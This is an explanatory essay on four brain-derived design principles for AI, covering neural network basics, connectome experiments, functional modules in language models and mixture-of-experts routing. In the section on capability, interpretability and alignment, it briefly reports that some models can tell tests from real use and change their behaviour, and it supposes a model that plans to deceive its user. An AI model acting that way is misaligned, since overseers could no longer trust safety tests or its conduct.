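# Modularity, plasticity, causal grounding and selective attention: four features of brains as design principles for AI

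## What it means to borrow a design principle from the brain

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. Nearly all of today's AI, including chatbots, runs on them. The simple unit began as a model of a nerve cell. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, trying to describe how the nervous system works in 1943, treated each neuron as a logic device that either turns on or doesn't, and argued that a network of such devices could perform simple calculations. Engineers have gone back to the brain for ideas ever since. They usually borrow a design principle, which is a feature of how brains work, stated abstractly enough to build in software without imitating cells and chemistry.

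Four such features are modularity, plasticity, causal grounding and selective attention.

A modular system is divided into parts whose components interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the system. When someone watches a friend in a red coat cross the street, one area of their cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) mainly processes the friend's face, another the movement and another the coat's colour. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) uses these specialised areas as a model for building AI from separate parts.

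Plasticity is the capacity of connections to change lastingly with experience. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, contrasts a physician, who improves with every patient, with most AI models, which stop changing when their training ends. A system has causal grounding when its internal states are tied to the world through knowledge of what its actions would change. In the paper's example, a child has spent months picking things up before encountering the word "heavy", and so already knows what lifting a heavy thing is like.

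Selective attention means favouring some signals over others because capacity is limited or the task requires it. A guest at a noisy party can follow one voice and ignore the rest. *Neural Brain* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this "cocktail party effect" to illustrate how goals shape perception.

Researchers mostly study these features in separate literatures. *Modularity is the Bedrock of …* (2026) argues for building AI from problem-specific modules, while Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, surveys brain-inspired learning, down to the changes at single synapses (the junctions between neurons). There is also no agreed list of what to borrow, and a different set of four would be easy to defend. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences*, offer six "first principles" of the brain: attractor networks, which settle into stable states; criticality,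 a balance point between two regimes of activity; random networks; sparse coding, in which few neurons are active at once; relational memory; and perceptual learning. Only perceptual learning, a kind of plasticity, clearly belongs to the four features here. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, want AI to adopt actions, compositional structure and memory for particular events. Actions relate to causal grounding and compositional structure to modularity, but event memory is an addition. Zador and colleagues would add the joint design of body and controller, and hardware that computes only when something happens.

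### How a neural network works

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In symbols,

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

where the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s the weights, $b$ a constant that shifts the threshold and $f$ a function that is not a straight line. (If $f$ were a straight line, a stack of many layers could do no more than a single layer.) The weights play the part of synapses, and they hold nearly everything a network has learned.

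Training begins with weights set more or less at random. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are. *Gradient descent* then changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the fraction is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Finding the slopes one weight at a time would take far too much computation in a network with billions of weights. *Backpropagation* finds them all in one backward pass, working from the last layer to the first and reusing at each layer what it computed for the layer after it. Rao and colleagues regard backpropagation as biologically implausible, so AI's main learning method may owe little to the brain.

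A *transformer language model* is a neural network that predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Attention layers mix information from different positions in the text, in proportions that depend on learned weights and on the tokens. Other layers then process each position separately. The output is a probability for every possible next token. To write, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

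Developers rarely release a model straight after this first round of training. They usually apply *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of data, for example to turn a predictor of web text into an assistant that answers questions. Fine-tuning and other refinements made after the main training account for a growing share of the progress in AI, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on that year's International AI Safety Report.

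*Ablation* means disabling part of a network to see what the part contributed. Neuroscientists had long done this to brains, and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied the method to two image-processing networks, damaging them and then retraining them to see how well they recovered. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) points out that the word now covers two activities. Engineers often remove a component to show that their new design needed it, while ablation in the neuroscientist's sense is meant to find out what a part does.

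### Copied, grown or merely named

A brain and a network can share a feature because engineers copied it from the brain. The standard example is the convolutional network, which processes images by applying the same small pattern detectors to every part of the picture and combining the results in later layers. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had mapped a similar hierarchy in the visual cortex, and Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun turned it into working networks.

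Training can also make a network resemble the brain without anyone designing it to. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) reports that the activity inside some vision networks, trained on images without brain recordings, predicts the activity of a monkey's visual cortex nearly as well as another monkey's does.

A feature of the brain and its AI counterpart may sometimes share little more than a name. The attention layer is the clearest candidate. Zador and colleagues trace it to selection in the cortex, and *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) traces it to human vision. But a standard attention layer computes a weighting over all the tokens available to it, while a guest at a noisy party selects one voice because they can't follow them all. Whether the layer borrows the brain's mechanism or only the name depends on how much that difference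 matters.

Engineers can copy a constraint from the brain and let training find the solution. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few biological constraints, such as a limited energy budget and firing rates that cannot fall below zero, are enough to push networks trained on a task towards brain-like solutions. Engineers can also arrive at a principle on their own. Rao and colleagues say that AI researchers discovered next-token prediction independently, while neuroscientists were looking for prediction signals in the brain.

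How an AI system came to resemble the brain affects what an engineer should do about the resemblance. If a feature was copied from the brain and works, that is some evidence that studying brains helps engineers. A feature that emerges during training may be just as useful, but its emergence gives no reason to build it in by hand, since the network acquired it anyway.

### Capability, interpretability and alignment

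Imitating the brain might improve an AI system's capability, interpretability or alignment. *Capability* is how well the system performs tasks, and can reasonably include how much data and computation it needs to do so. *Interpretability* is how well people can work out what a network computes and why. *Alignment* is how closely a system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend.

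Advocates of brain-inspired design often promise all of these together; the full title of Rao and colleagues' paper speaks of "Safe, Interpretable and Human-Like AI". There is no general reason why they should arrive together. Feather and colleagues stress that two systems with very different internal workings can produce the same outputs, so good performance says little about whether anyone can understand what is going on inside. Resemblance to the brain doesn't settle that either. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* links the brain's separation of functions with interpretability, but Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025), in *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, complain that brain-inspired AI has mostly copied structure, such as layers and parallel processing, and has ended up with black boxes. (Brains, after all, are not easy to interpret.)

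A model can also be interpretable without being aligned. If an engineer could identify the exact part of a model that plans to deceive its user, the model would still be planning to do so. Finding that part makes a repair more likely, but someone has to make the repair and check that it worked.

Capability can even make alignment harder to achieve, or at least to measure. According to the International AI Safety Report, as relayed in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. This ability makes a good result on a safety test less reassuring. Plasticity could create a similar conflict, because a model that kept learning from its users might become steadily more useful while drifting away from the conduct its developers had trained into it.

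### How strong is the evidence?

The weakest evidence that a brain-inspired feature helps is that a system with the feature beats an older system. The newer system usually also has more data, more computation or more careful tuning, and any of these could explain the gain. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) complained that authors too often propose many changes at once without the ablations that would show which one mattered. Tuning alone can produce an impressive result. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimisers, which use gradients to update a network's weights. Most of the speedups that earlier work had claimed over the standard optimiser disappeared once every optimiser was tuned fairly. The best optimisers trained the largest networks, with 1.2 billion weights, only 1.1 times as fast as the standard one.

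A better comparison is a *matched control*, a system with the same data, size and computation, and ideally the same amount of tuning, that lacks only the feature under test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that even a clean result from such a comparison holds for the benchmark used and may not carry over to another, and that a single training run is not enough to establish it.

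A matched control also cannot show that the brain's version of the feature is what helped. A network with brain-like modules might beat one without modules simply because any division into modules helps, even a random one. The strongest test therefore compares the brain's version of the feature with an arbitrary, non-biological version. If both perform the same, the feature may well be worth having, but biology supplied only the idea for it.

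Research on connectomes, the wiring diagrams of nervous systems, shows how much the apparent benefit of brain-like wiring can depend on the choice of control. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, trained a network with the wiring of a fruit fly's visual system to detect the direction of a moving edge. After five training steps, its error was 0.514, compared with 0.698 for a randomly wired network with the same number of connections. But both networks had started from weights already adapted to the fly's wiring. When Dhiman trained both from scratch, the random network performed better by 0.002.

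The fly network still had slightly lower overall activity, but this difference disappeared when Dhiman compared it with a stricter control. That control keeps the number of connections each unit sends and receives but changes which units they link. I put less weight on this second result.

The 250,000 swaps used to make the "rewired" network could move at most 500,000 of the roughly 1.5 million connections, so it kept at least two thirds of the fly's own wiring. Training also lasted only five or ten steps, so an advantage that takes longer to appear would not show up.

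Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, got a much more favourable result when they used the wiring of the whole fly brain to control a simulated fly body. In the hardest walking condition, with fast turning, the angle error was 8.3 degrees. It rose to 13.6 degrees when they swapped which neurons were connected to each other, and was 13.9 degrees for a standard layered network with more trainable weights. The comparison with the rewired network was not perfectly even, because its connections all had the same strength while those in the fly network varied. But a version of the fly network with equal strengths also beat all the non-fly networks.

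Swapping partners destroys every kind of order in the wiring, though, including kinds that have nothing to do with brains. Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, dealt with this problem using human connectomes. They left the connections inside each network fixed and trained only a final layer that reads out the answer, so that any advantage had to come from structure the network never learned. They also noticed that the usual rewiring changes two things at once: which regions connect, and which connections are strong. Let $s$ be the connectome's score, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the rewired networks' scores. Let $\bar{s}$ be the connectome's average score when its wiring stays put but its connection strengths follow the same rule as in the rewired networks. Then

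$$\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\bar{s}-\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{s-\bar{s}}{\sigma}.$$

The advantage that earlier studies reported has two parts, one from the wiring and one from the placement of strong connections. Across 200 adult connectomes, with the simplest kind of rewiring, the reported advantage was 0.98 standard deviations, and it shrank to 0.70 for wiring alone. Across 524 newborns, the wiring advantage was larger, at 2.28.

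Bertamini and colleagues also tested a non-biological control, a Watts–Strogatz graph, which starts as a regular ring of neighbours and gains a few random shortcuts. It matched the connectome in size and in the number and strength of its connections, and performed as well or better. Human wiring therefore beats scrambled wiring, but so does a pattern generated by a simple algorithm. Jin and colleagues did not test a graph of this kind, so it remains unclear whether their simulated fly benefits from a fly's wiring in particular or would do as well with some other orderly pattern.

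## What counts as a module in a brain and in a neural network

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, did much to shape the idea of a module as a part that interacts strongly within itself and weakly with everything else. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he called systems built this way "nearly decomposable" and gave a building as an example. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room even out within hours, while the differences between rooms last for days. To predict one cubicle's temperature over the next hour, an engineer can ignore the other rooms. To predict temperatures over the next week, the engineer can treat each room as a single object with an average temperature.

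Near-decomposability comes in degrees, and the concept does not specify what counts as interaction. In a brain or a neural network, interaction could mean connections, which gives *structural modularity*, where neurons form groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. It could also mean dependence between tasks. This gives *functional modularity*, a division in what the parts do, which researchers usually test by ablation, removing a part and checking which tasks the system then performs worse. Brain injuries supply similar evidence. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces and others the ability to see motion, while the rest of their thinking stays normal.

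The philosopher Jerry Fodor used "module" in a stricter sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine marks of a mental module that he proposed in 1983, among them speed, automatic operation, a narrow subject matter and a fixed place in the brain. The most important is *informational encapsulation*: a module can use only its own input and its own stored information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal in length, even after the viewer has measured them. The viewer's knowledge doesn't reach the part of the mind that estimates length.

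Fodor thought that perception and language were modular in this sense and that reasoning was not, since almost anything a person believes might bear on a new question. Later writers who disagreed often loosened the definition. Peter Carruthers, who argued that the whole mind is modular, dropped Fodor's version of encapsulation, and others count any functionally specialised mechanism as a module. An ordinary transformer has little that Fodor would count as a module, because each neuron in a layer can draw on everything that earlier layers have computed at its position in the text. Claims about modules in language models are therefore nearly always about structure or function rather than encapsulation.

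### Measuring structure

The standard measure of structural modularity comes from the physicist Mark Newman. It takes a proposed division of a network into groups and compares the links inside the groups with the number one would expect by chance:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $m$ is the number of links in the network, $L_c$ is the number of links with both ends in group $c$, and $d_c$ is the number of link ends attached to its members. The fraction $L_c/m$ is the share of links inside the group. The squared term is roughly the share that would fall there if someone cut every link in half and rejoined the ends at random.

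Two triangles joined by a single link have seven links in all, so $m = 7$. Each triangle has three internal links. Two of its corners have two link ends each and the corner joined to the other triangle has three, so $d = 7$. Each triangle contributes $3/7 - (7/14)^2 \approx 0.18$, and $Q$ is about 0.36. Moving one of the joined corners into the other triangle's group lowers $Q$ to 0.12, and putting all six corners in one group lowers it to zero. The maximum for two groups of equal size is 0.5, so 0.36 is fairly high.

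When researchers don't know the groups in advance, they search for the division of the network with the highest $Q$. This search finds apparent groups even in random networks, so a network's $Q$ means little unless researchers compare it with the $Q$ of random networks.

### A divided network need not divide its work

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether a high $Q$ leads to functional modularity. They built a network from two modules of 25 neurons, each fully connected internally, and showed each module its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. This task has an obvious modular solution, in which each module recognises its own digit and sends the other module a single bit, "odd" or "even".

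Béna and Goodman controlled the fraction $p$ of possible links that existed between the modules. In this network Newman's measure reduces to

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p},$$

which runs from 0 when every possible link exists to 0.5 when none does. They then looked for specialisation in three ways. They froze the trained network and trained a small reader to recover each digit from one module's activity. They trained a reader on both modules together and disabled one of them. They also held one digit fixed while varying the other, to see how far a module's activity stayed the same. An earlier version of the work, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used a slightly different set of measures and turned each into a score:

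$$S = \frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}},$$

where $M_{\text{own}}$ measures how strongly a module is tied to its own digit and $M_{\text{other}}$ how strongly it is tied to the other one. A score of 0 means no specialisation and 1 means complete specialisation.

The modules of 25 neurons specialised only weakly even when $Q$ was above 0.4, and their specialisation scores rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum. In the 2021 version, with 100 neurons in each module, two of the three measures did not begin to rise until $Q$ passed 0.49, where fewer than one in a hundred of the possible links between the modules were present. At a $Q$ of 0.35, about the same as that of the two triangles, there was little or no specialisation.

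Specialisation disappeared when the two digits tended to be the same, because knowing one digit revealed much about the other. When both modules saw both digits, they specialised mainly if they were too small for either to recognise both. Specialisation also changed over time, so a module could recognise the left-hand digit at one time step but not at the next. In densely linked networks, specialisation collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate.

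This is a toy network, and the task may exaggerate the result because the modules need to exchange only one bit, and even a few links give them far more capacity than that. Béna and Goodman also noticed that one module sometimes made all the decisions while the other supplied context, which is arguably a division of labour that their measures miss. Still, a network that was practically designed to specialise mostly didn't, which shows that we can't infer function from a wiring diagram alone.

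*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network's weights into clusters lowers accuracy without giving the clusters meaningful roles, but that groups of neurons that compete for inputs during training do specialise, with almost no loss of accuracy. *New maps of brain activity challenge century-old anatomical boundaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports that electrical activity in the mouse prefrontal cortex follows the flow of information better than it follows the boundaries anatomists drew from the tissue's appearance.

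### Functional modules in language models

A network can also develop functional divisions that are not built into its architecture. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) examined six language models with 24 billion to 123 billion weights, none of which was built with separate compartments for different kinds of thinking. The researchers assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), reasoning about the physical world and reasoning about other people. Each domain corresponds to a different network of regions in the human brain, although nobody has yet tested many of the individual tasks on people in a brain scanner.

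To find the neurons that matter for a task, Han and colleagues used *attribution patching*. They began with pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They ran both problems through the model and recorded the activity of every neuron in the layers that process each position separately. Backpropagation then gave them the effect that a tiny change in each neuron's activity would have on the model's preference for 101 over 102. A neuron's score is the product of the two quantities:

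$$a_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_i}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activity on the original problem, $z_i'$ its activity on the altered one, and $D$ the model's preference for the original answer over the altered one. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and also influences the answer. Attribution patching uses a linear approximation to estimate all the neurons' effects at once. Measuring them directly would require swapping the activity of one neuron at a time and rerunning the model for each, and these models have more than a million such neurons.

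For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the two lists are equally long, they share about 23% of their neurons in the first case and about 6% in the second. Two random lists would overlap by only about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains, such as grammar and physics, share far more neurons than expected by chance.

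Because attribution patching only estimates a neuron's influence, the researchers also intervened directly. They took the top neurons for one task, replaced their activity while the model worked on a different task, and measured the loss of accuracy. The loss averaged 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The breakdown by domain, from Han and colleagues, is less even:

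| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within the domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

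The case is strongest for language. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant.

The size of the losses also depends on how one disables a neuron. In the main experiment, Han and colleagues gave the neurons the activity they would have had on the altered version of the problem, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they set the neurons to their average activity instead, the loss in one model with 32 billion weights fell from 32.9 points to 8.0 within formal reasoning, and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Swapping also leaves a neuron unchanged if it is equally active on both versions of a problem, even if the model needs it for both. Averaging avoids this problem, and it lowered performance in the other domains by no more than one point. The separation between domains therefore remains under averaging, but the damage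 is much smaller than in the main experiment.

A wider cut-off weakens the contrast. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. The change is partly because larger samples from the same pool must overlap more. But the contrast in accuracy losses also weakened. In the 32-billion-weight model, disabling the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points in other domains. Specialisation is concentrated in a small fraction of the neurons, and the much larger population outside it is more mixed.

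Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, and seven of the nine physics tasks share a template, so the groups might reflect wording more than reasoning. Han and colleagues compared groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match by chance. Grouping the tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78. Grouping them by the similarity of their text scored at most 0.39, so wording explains only part of the pattern.

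Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, a much older model with 124 million weights. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time on the language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the reasoning domains, where guessing would give 25%. It tended to prefer the same answer for both versions. GPT-2 separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. They conclude that the modules depend on being able to do the tasks. That seems plausible, but GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the other models and was trained differently. An early training checkpoint of one of the six models would have been a better control.

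### Distributed skills in the same kind of model

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion. They used three models from the Llama 2 family and 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, and asked ChatGPT 3.5 which cognitive skills each question required. For each set, they removed the weights that mattered least and recorded how much of each weight matrix remained. From these results and ChatGPT's answers, they linked each skill to the matrices it seemed to rely on. They then sorted the skills into communities using a standard algorithm that searches for divisions with a high $Q$.

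Those communities did not match the categories of cognitive science, such as memory, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between about −0.05 and 0.08, as expected from random grouping. Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned only the matrices associated with a given group of skills. Those matrices changed more than others did when fine-tuned in the same way, but the model was not clearly more accurate than after fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen matrices. Accuracy was highest when they fine-tuned the whole model.

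The scores of 0.78 and roughly zero on the same index are compatible because the studies measure different things. Bhandari and colleagues use "module" for a whole weight matrix. Each layer has seven of these matrices, each with millions of weights. Han and colleagues looked at single neurons and found that the important ones for all four domains sit mostly in the same middle and late layers. A method that treats each matrix as a single unit would obscure the separation between domains even if each domain relied on entirely different neurons.

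The tasks also differ. Changing one number in a sum isolates arithmetic, whereas an exam question may require reading, memory and reasoning at once, and Bhandari and colleagues relied on a chatbot to list the skills involved. Their result is evidence against the idea that each large component of a language model has its own mental faculty, but it has little bearing on small groups of neurons. In practice, knowing where a skill was concentrated did not help them improve it.

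The findings of *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) fall somewhere in between. The researchers borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain, and picked out the units that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. In all ten models where they disabled the top 1% of these units, language ability collapsed, while disabling the same number of random units had little effect. Similar tests found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the models and for social understanding in only four. The largest of those models had 13 billion weights, so perhaps division within reasoning appears only in more capable models, as the GPT-2 comparison also suggests. Or the borrowed tests may be worse at finding reasoning units than language units.

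### Hard cases

Individual neurons in the brain often serve several functions. SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible Than We Thought* (2026), a report from Columbia University, describes recordings of more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. Clearly specialized neurons were mainly in regions that receive sensory signals. Elsewhere, most neurons responded to shifting mixtures of what the animal saw, how it moved and what it was deciding. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute identifies the underlying paper as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*, published in *Nature* in 2026.

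Such mixing can be useful. Suppose one neuron signals whether a light is on ($x = 1$) and another whether a tone is playing ($y = 1$). No weighted sum of $x$ and $y$ with a single threshold can pick out the cases where exactly one is present. If a third neuron responds only to the combination, $xy$, then the sum $x + y - 2xy$ is 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise. *Neural population coding* makes the general point that mixed responses let later brain areas extract many kinds of information with simple sums. In an early version of the Columbia study, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of separability was close to its maximum in every region they examined.

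Neuroscientists disagree about how common specialised neurons are. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, some researchers point to cells that fire only when a rat makes a decision. Others reply that recording with a single electrode tends to miss the less selective cells nearby. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* cites evidence that anatomically distinct cells in the frontal cortex encode particular aspects of behaviour.

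Mixed neurons conflict with the idea that every neuron in a module has the same job, but they are much less of a problem for modularity at a larger scale. When researchers pool neurons from many regions of the mouse cortex, the neurons fall into groups that follow the brain's broad layout. Modules can therefore be distinct from one another even if each neuron does several of the jobs within its own module.

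Whole regions do several jobs too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the fusiform face area, once supposed to deal only with faces, also becomes active when people look at cars and birds, and that Broca's area, famous for speech, takes part in recognising and sequencing actions. Reuse on this scale counts against modules that own their piece of brain exclusively. It is compatible with functional modularity as a matter of degree, provided that damage to a region still harms some abilities much more than others. (Activity in a scanner doesn't settle this, because a region can be active during a task that the person could do without it.)

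Han and colleagues point out that people who have a hemisphere removed early in life to treat epilepsy can develop close to normal cognitive abilities. Intelligence therefore doesn't require two hemispheres, or language on the left. Functional modules may still be necessary, since the remaining hemisphere may develop its own, but a module can't be defined by a fixed location in the brain.

A stranger difficulty with artificial networks is that they can store more features than they have neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. For example, two neurons can store three features. The activity of the two neurons can be drawn as a point on a plane, and each feature as an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. To read out a feature, the network measures how far the current activity points along that feature's arrow and sets negative values to zero. If only the first feature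 is present, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are present together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, which become ½, ½ and 0, so both features come out at half strength. The scheme works well as long as features rarely occur together, and most things that a text might mention are absent from any given sentence.

When each neuron takes part in several features, single neurons are the wrong unit for finding modules, because two unrelated skills may share neurons while using different directions in the same space. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin therefore looked for modules among features. They re-expressed each layer of two small Gemma 3 models as 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at a time, and linked features that tend to be active together. The resulting networks had modular communities,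 and several of their statistics were close to those of cortical networks. But features may be active together only because their topics occur together in text. Showing that the communities do separate jobs would require ablation.

### If modules grow by themselves

Han and colleagues suggest that modules form because separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with each other, both while the model is working and while it is learning. They also note that training doesn't penalise a language model for using more neurons, so saving energy, a common explanation for specialisation in brains, cannot be the only cause. Resources can still matter, because even a model with unlimited energy has a limited number of neurons. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, resource scarcity was one of the most reliable ways to produce specialisation.

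If modules emerge in model after model during training, this suggests they are part of a good solution and not just an accident of biology, although a by-product could appear just as regularly. It also gives engineers less reason to design modules by hand. Designed modules have to offer something that emergent ones lack, such as needing less computation, which is the usual reason for using a mixture-of-experts layer, or having boundaries clean enough that someone can remove one module without disturbing the rest.

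## Networks built from modules, and how well they perform

The modules that engineers most often build into large language models are the experts in a *mixture of experts*. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. In a mixture of experts, several parallel subnetworks, the experts, replace the part of a layer that processes each position separately. A small component called the router sends each token to only a few of them.

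### One token, four experts

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the usual calculation. A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, $x$. The router multiplies $x$ by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one score $h_i$ for each expert, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}.$$

Suppose there are four experts, with scores of 3.40, 2.71, 1.39 and 0. Their exponentials are about 30, 15, 4 and 1, which add up to 50, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. If the layer keeps the top two, experts 3 and 4 do no work on this token, and the output is

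$$y = 0.60\,E_1(x) + 0.30\,E_2(x),$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. Some models first rescale the two remaining weights to 0.67 and 0.33 so that they add up to 1. The next token may go to a different pair of experts.

During training, only experts 1 and 2 learn from this token, because the other two had no effect on the output. An expert that happens to get more work early on therefore improves faster, and the router then sends it still more. Without some correction, models tend to rely on a few experts and leave the rest undertrained. Developers usually add a balancing term to the loss, which Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, write as

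$$L_{\text{balance}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i.$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ the average probability the router gives it. If every token had the probabilities in the example, the first two experts would each process all the tokens and the term would be $4 \times (0.60 + 0.30) = 3.6$. If the work were spread evenly, each expert would process half of the tokens at an average probability of 0.25, and the term would be 2. The fractions alone can't guide gradient descent, since a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change which experts are chosen. It does change the probabilities, and because they are multiplied by $f_i$, training lowers them most for the busiest experts.

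### Where the design came from and what it gains

In *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, Salatiello (2026) traces the mixture of experts to Jacobs and colleagues, who in 1991 combined the outputs of several networks in a weighted sum. Designers of modular networks at the time wanted to imitate the modularity of brains and to make learning faster. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues used a sparse version, in which most experts stay idle, to expand a language model's capacity a thousandfold with only modestly more computation. The Switch Transformer of 2022 sent each token to a single expert and trained seven times as fast. More recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 have hundreds of experts in a layer. Brains partly inspired the original idea, but the design spread because it saves computation.

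Wang, Bhagia and Min measured the saving fairly directly by training a dense model and a mixture of experts on the same 130 billion tokens, with each model using about 1 billion weights per token. The mixture averaged 60.1% on nine multiple-choice tests, against 54.1% for the dense model, and 51.0% against 41.5% on five tests that require written answers. The comparison matches data and computation but deliberately not size. The mixture had 14 billion weights in total, since the design is meant to add weights without adding computation per token. The extra weights still take up memory, because the computer has to hold even the idle experts. A dense model with 14 billion weights might well score higher, but it would need many times the computation for each token.

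None of this requires the experts to have recognisable specialities, and the gain would be just as useful if they had none.

### Do experts specialise by subject?

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes disagreement among researchers over whether "expert" subnetworks specialise in subjects such as biology or law, as their name suggests. The developers of the open model OLMoE, for example, reported in 2025 that its experts favoured broad subjects, while other teams found that routing mostly followed individual words or grammar.

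In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) rejected the idea that experts specialise by subject. They gave three models exam questions from nine fields and found that, in the layers they reported, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received up to 70.5% of the routing weight whatever the field. One of the models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, already has two shared experts for general work, which process every token, yet a committee still formed among its other experts. When the researchers disabled the committee in a single layer of that model, correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer.

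The committee is probably real, but this experiment may exaggerate its importance. Wang, Xu and colleagues did not systematically compare the damage from disabling the committee with the damage from disabling other experts. They also recorded the routing at the last token of each question, and the end of a multiple-choice question may look much the same in chemistry as in law.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, give another reason to be careful about where one measures. They found that prompts on unrelated subjects can activate nearly identical experts while the model is reading, and different ones once it starts to write. Their explanation of routing is simple. If $u$ and $v$ are the internal states of two tokens and $W$ is the router's matrix of weights, then

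$$\|Wu - Wv\| \le \|W\|\,\|u - v\|.$$

Tokens with similar internal states must get similar scores. A shared subject affects routing only by making the states more similar. In the first layer of the model gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence and in one about programming. The overlap shrank in later layers, where a token's state depends more on its context. Similar scores don't imply similar states, so two very different tokens can end up with the same experts.

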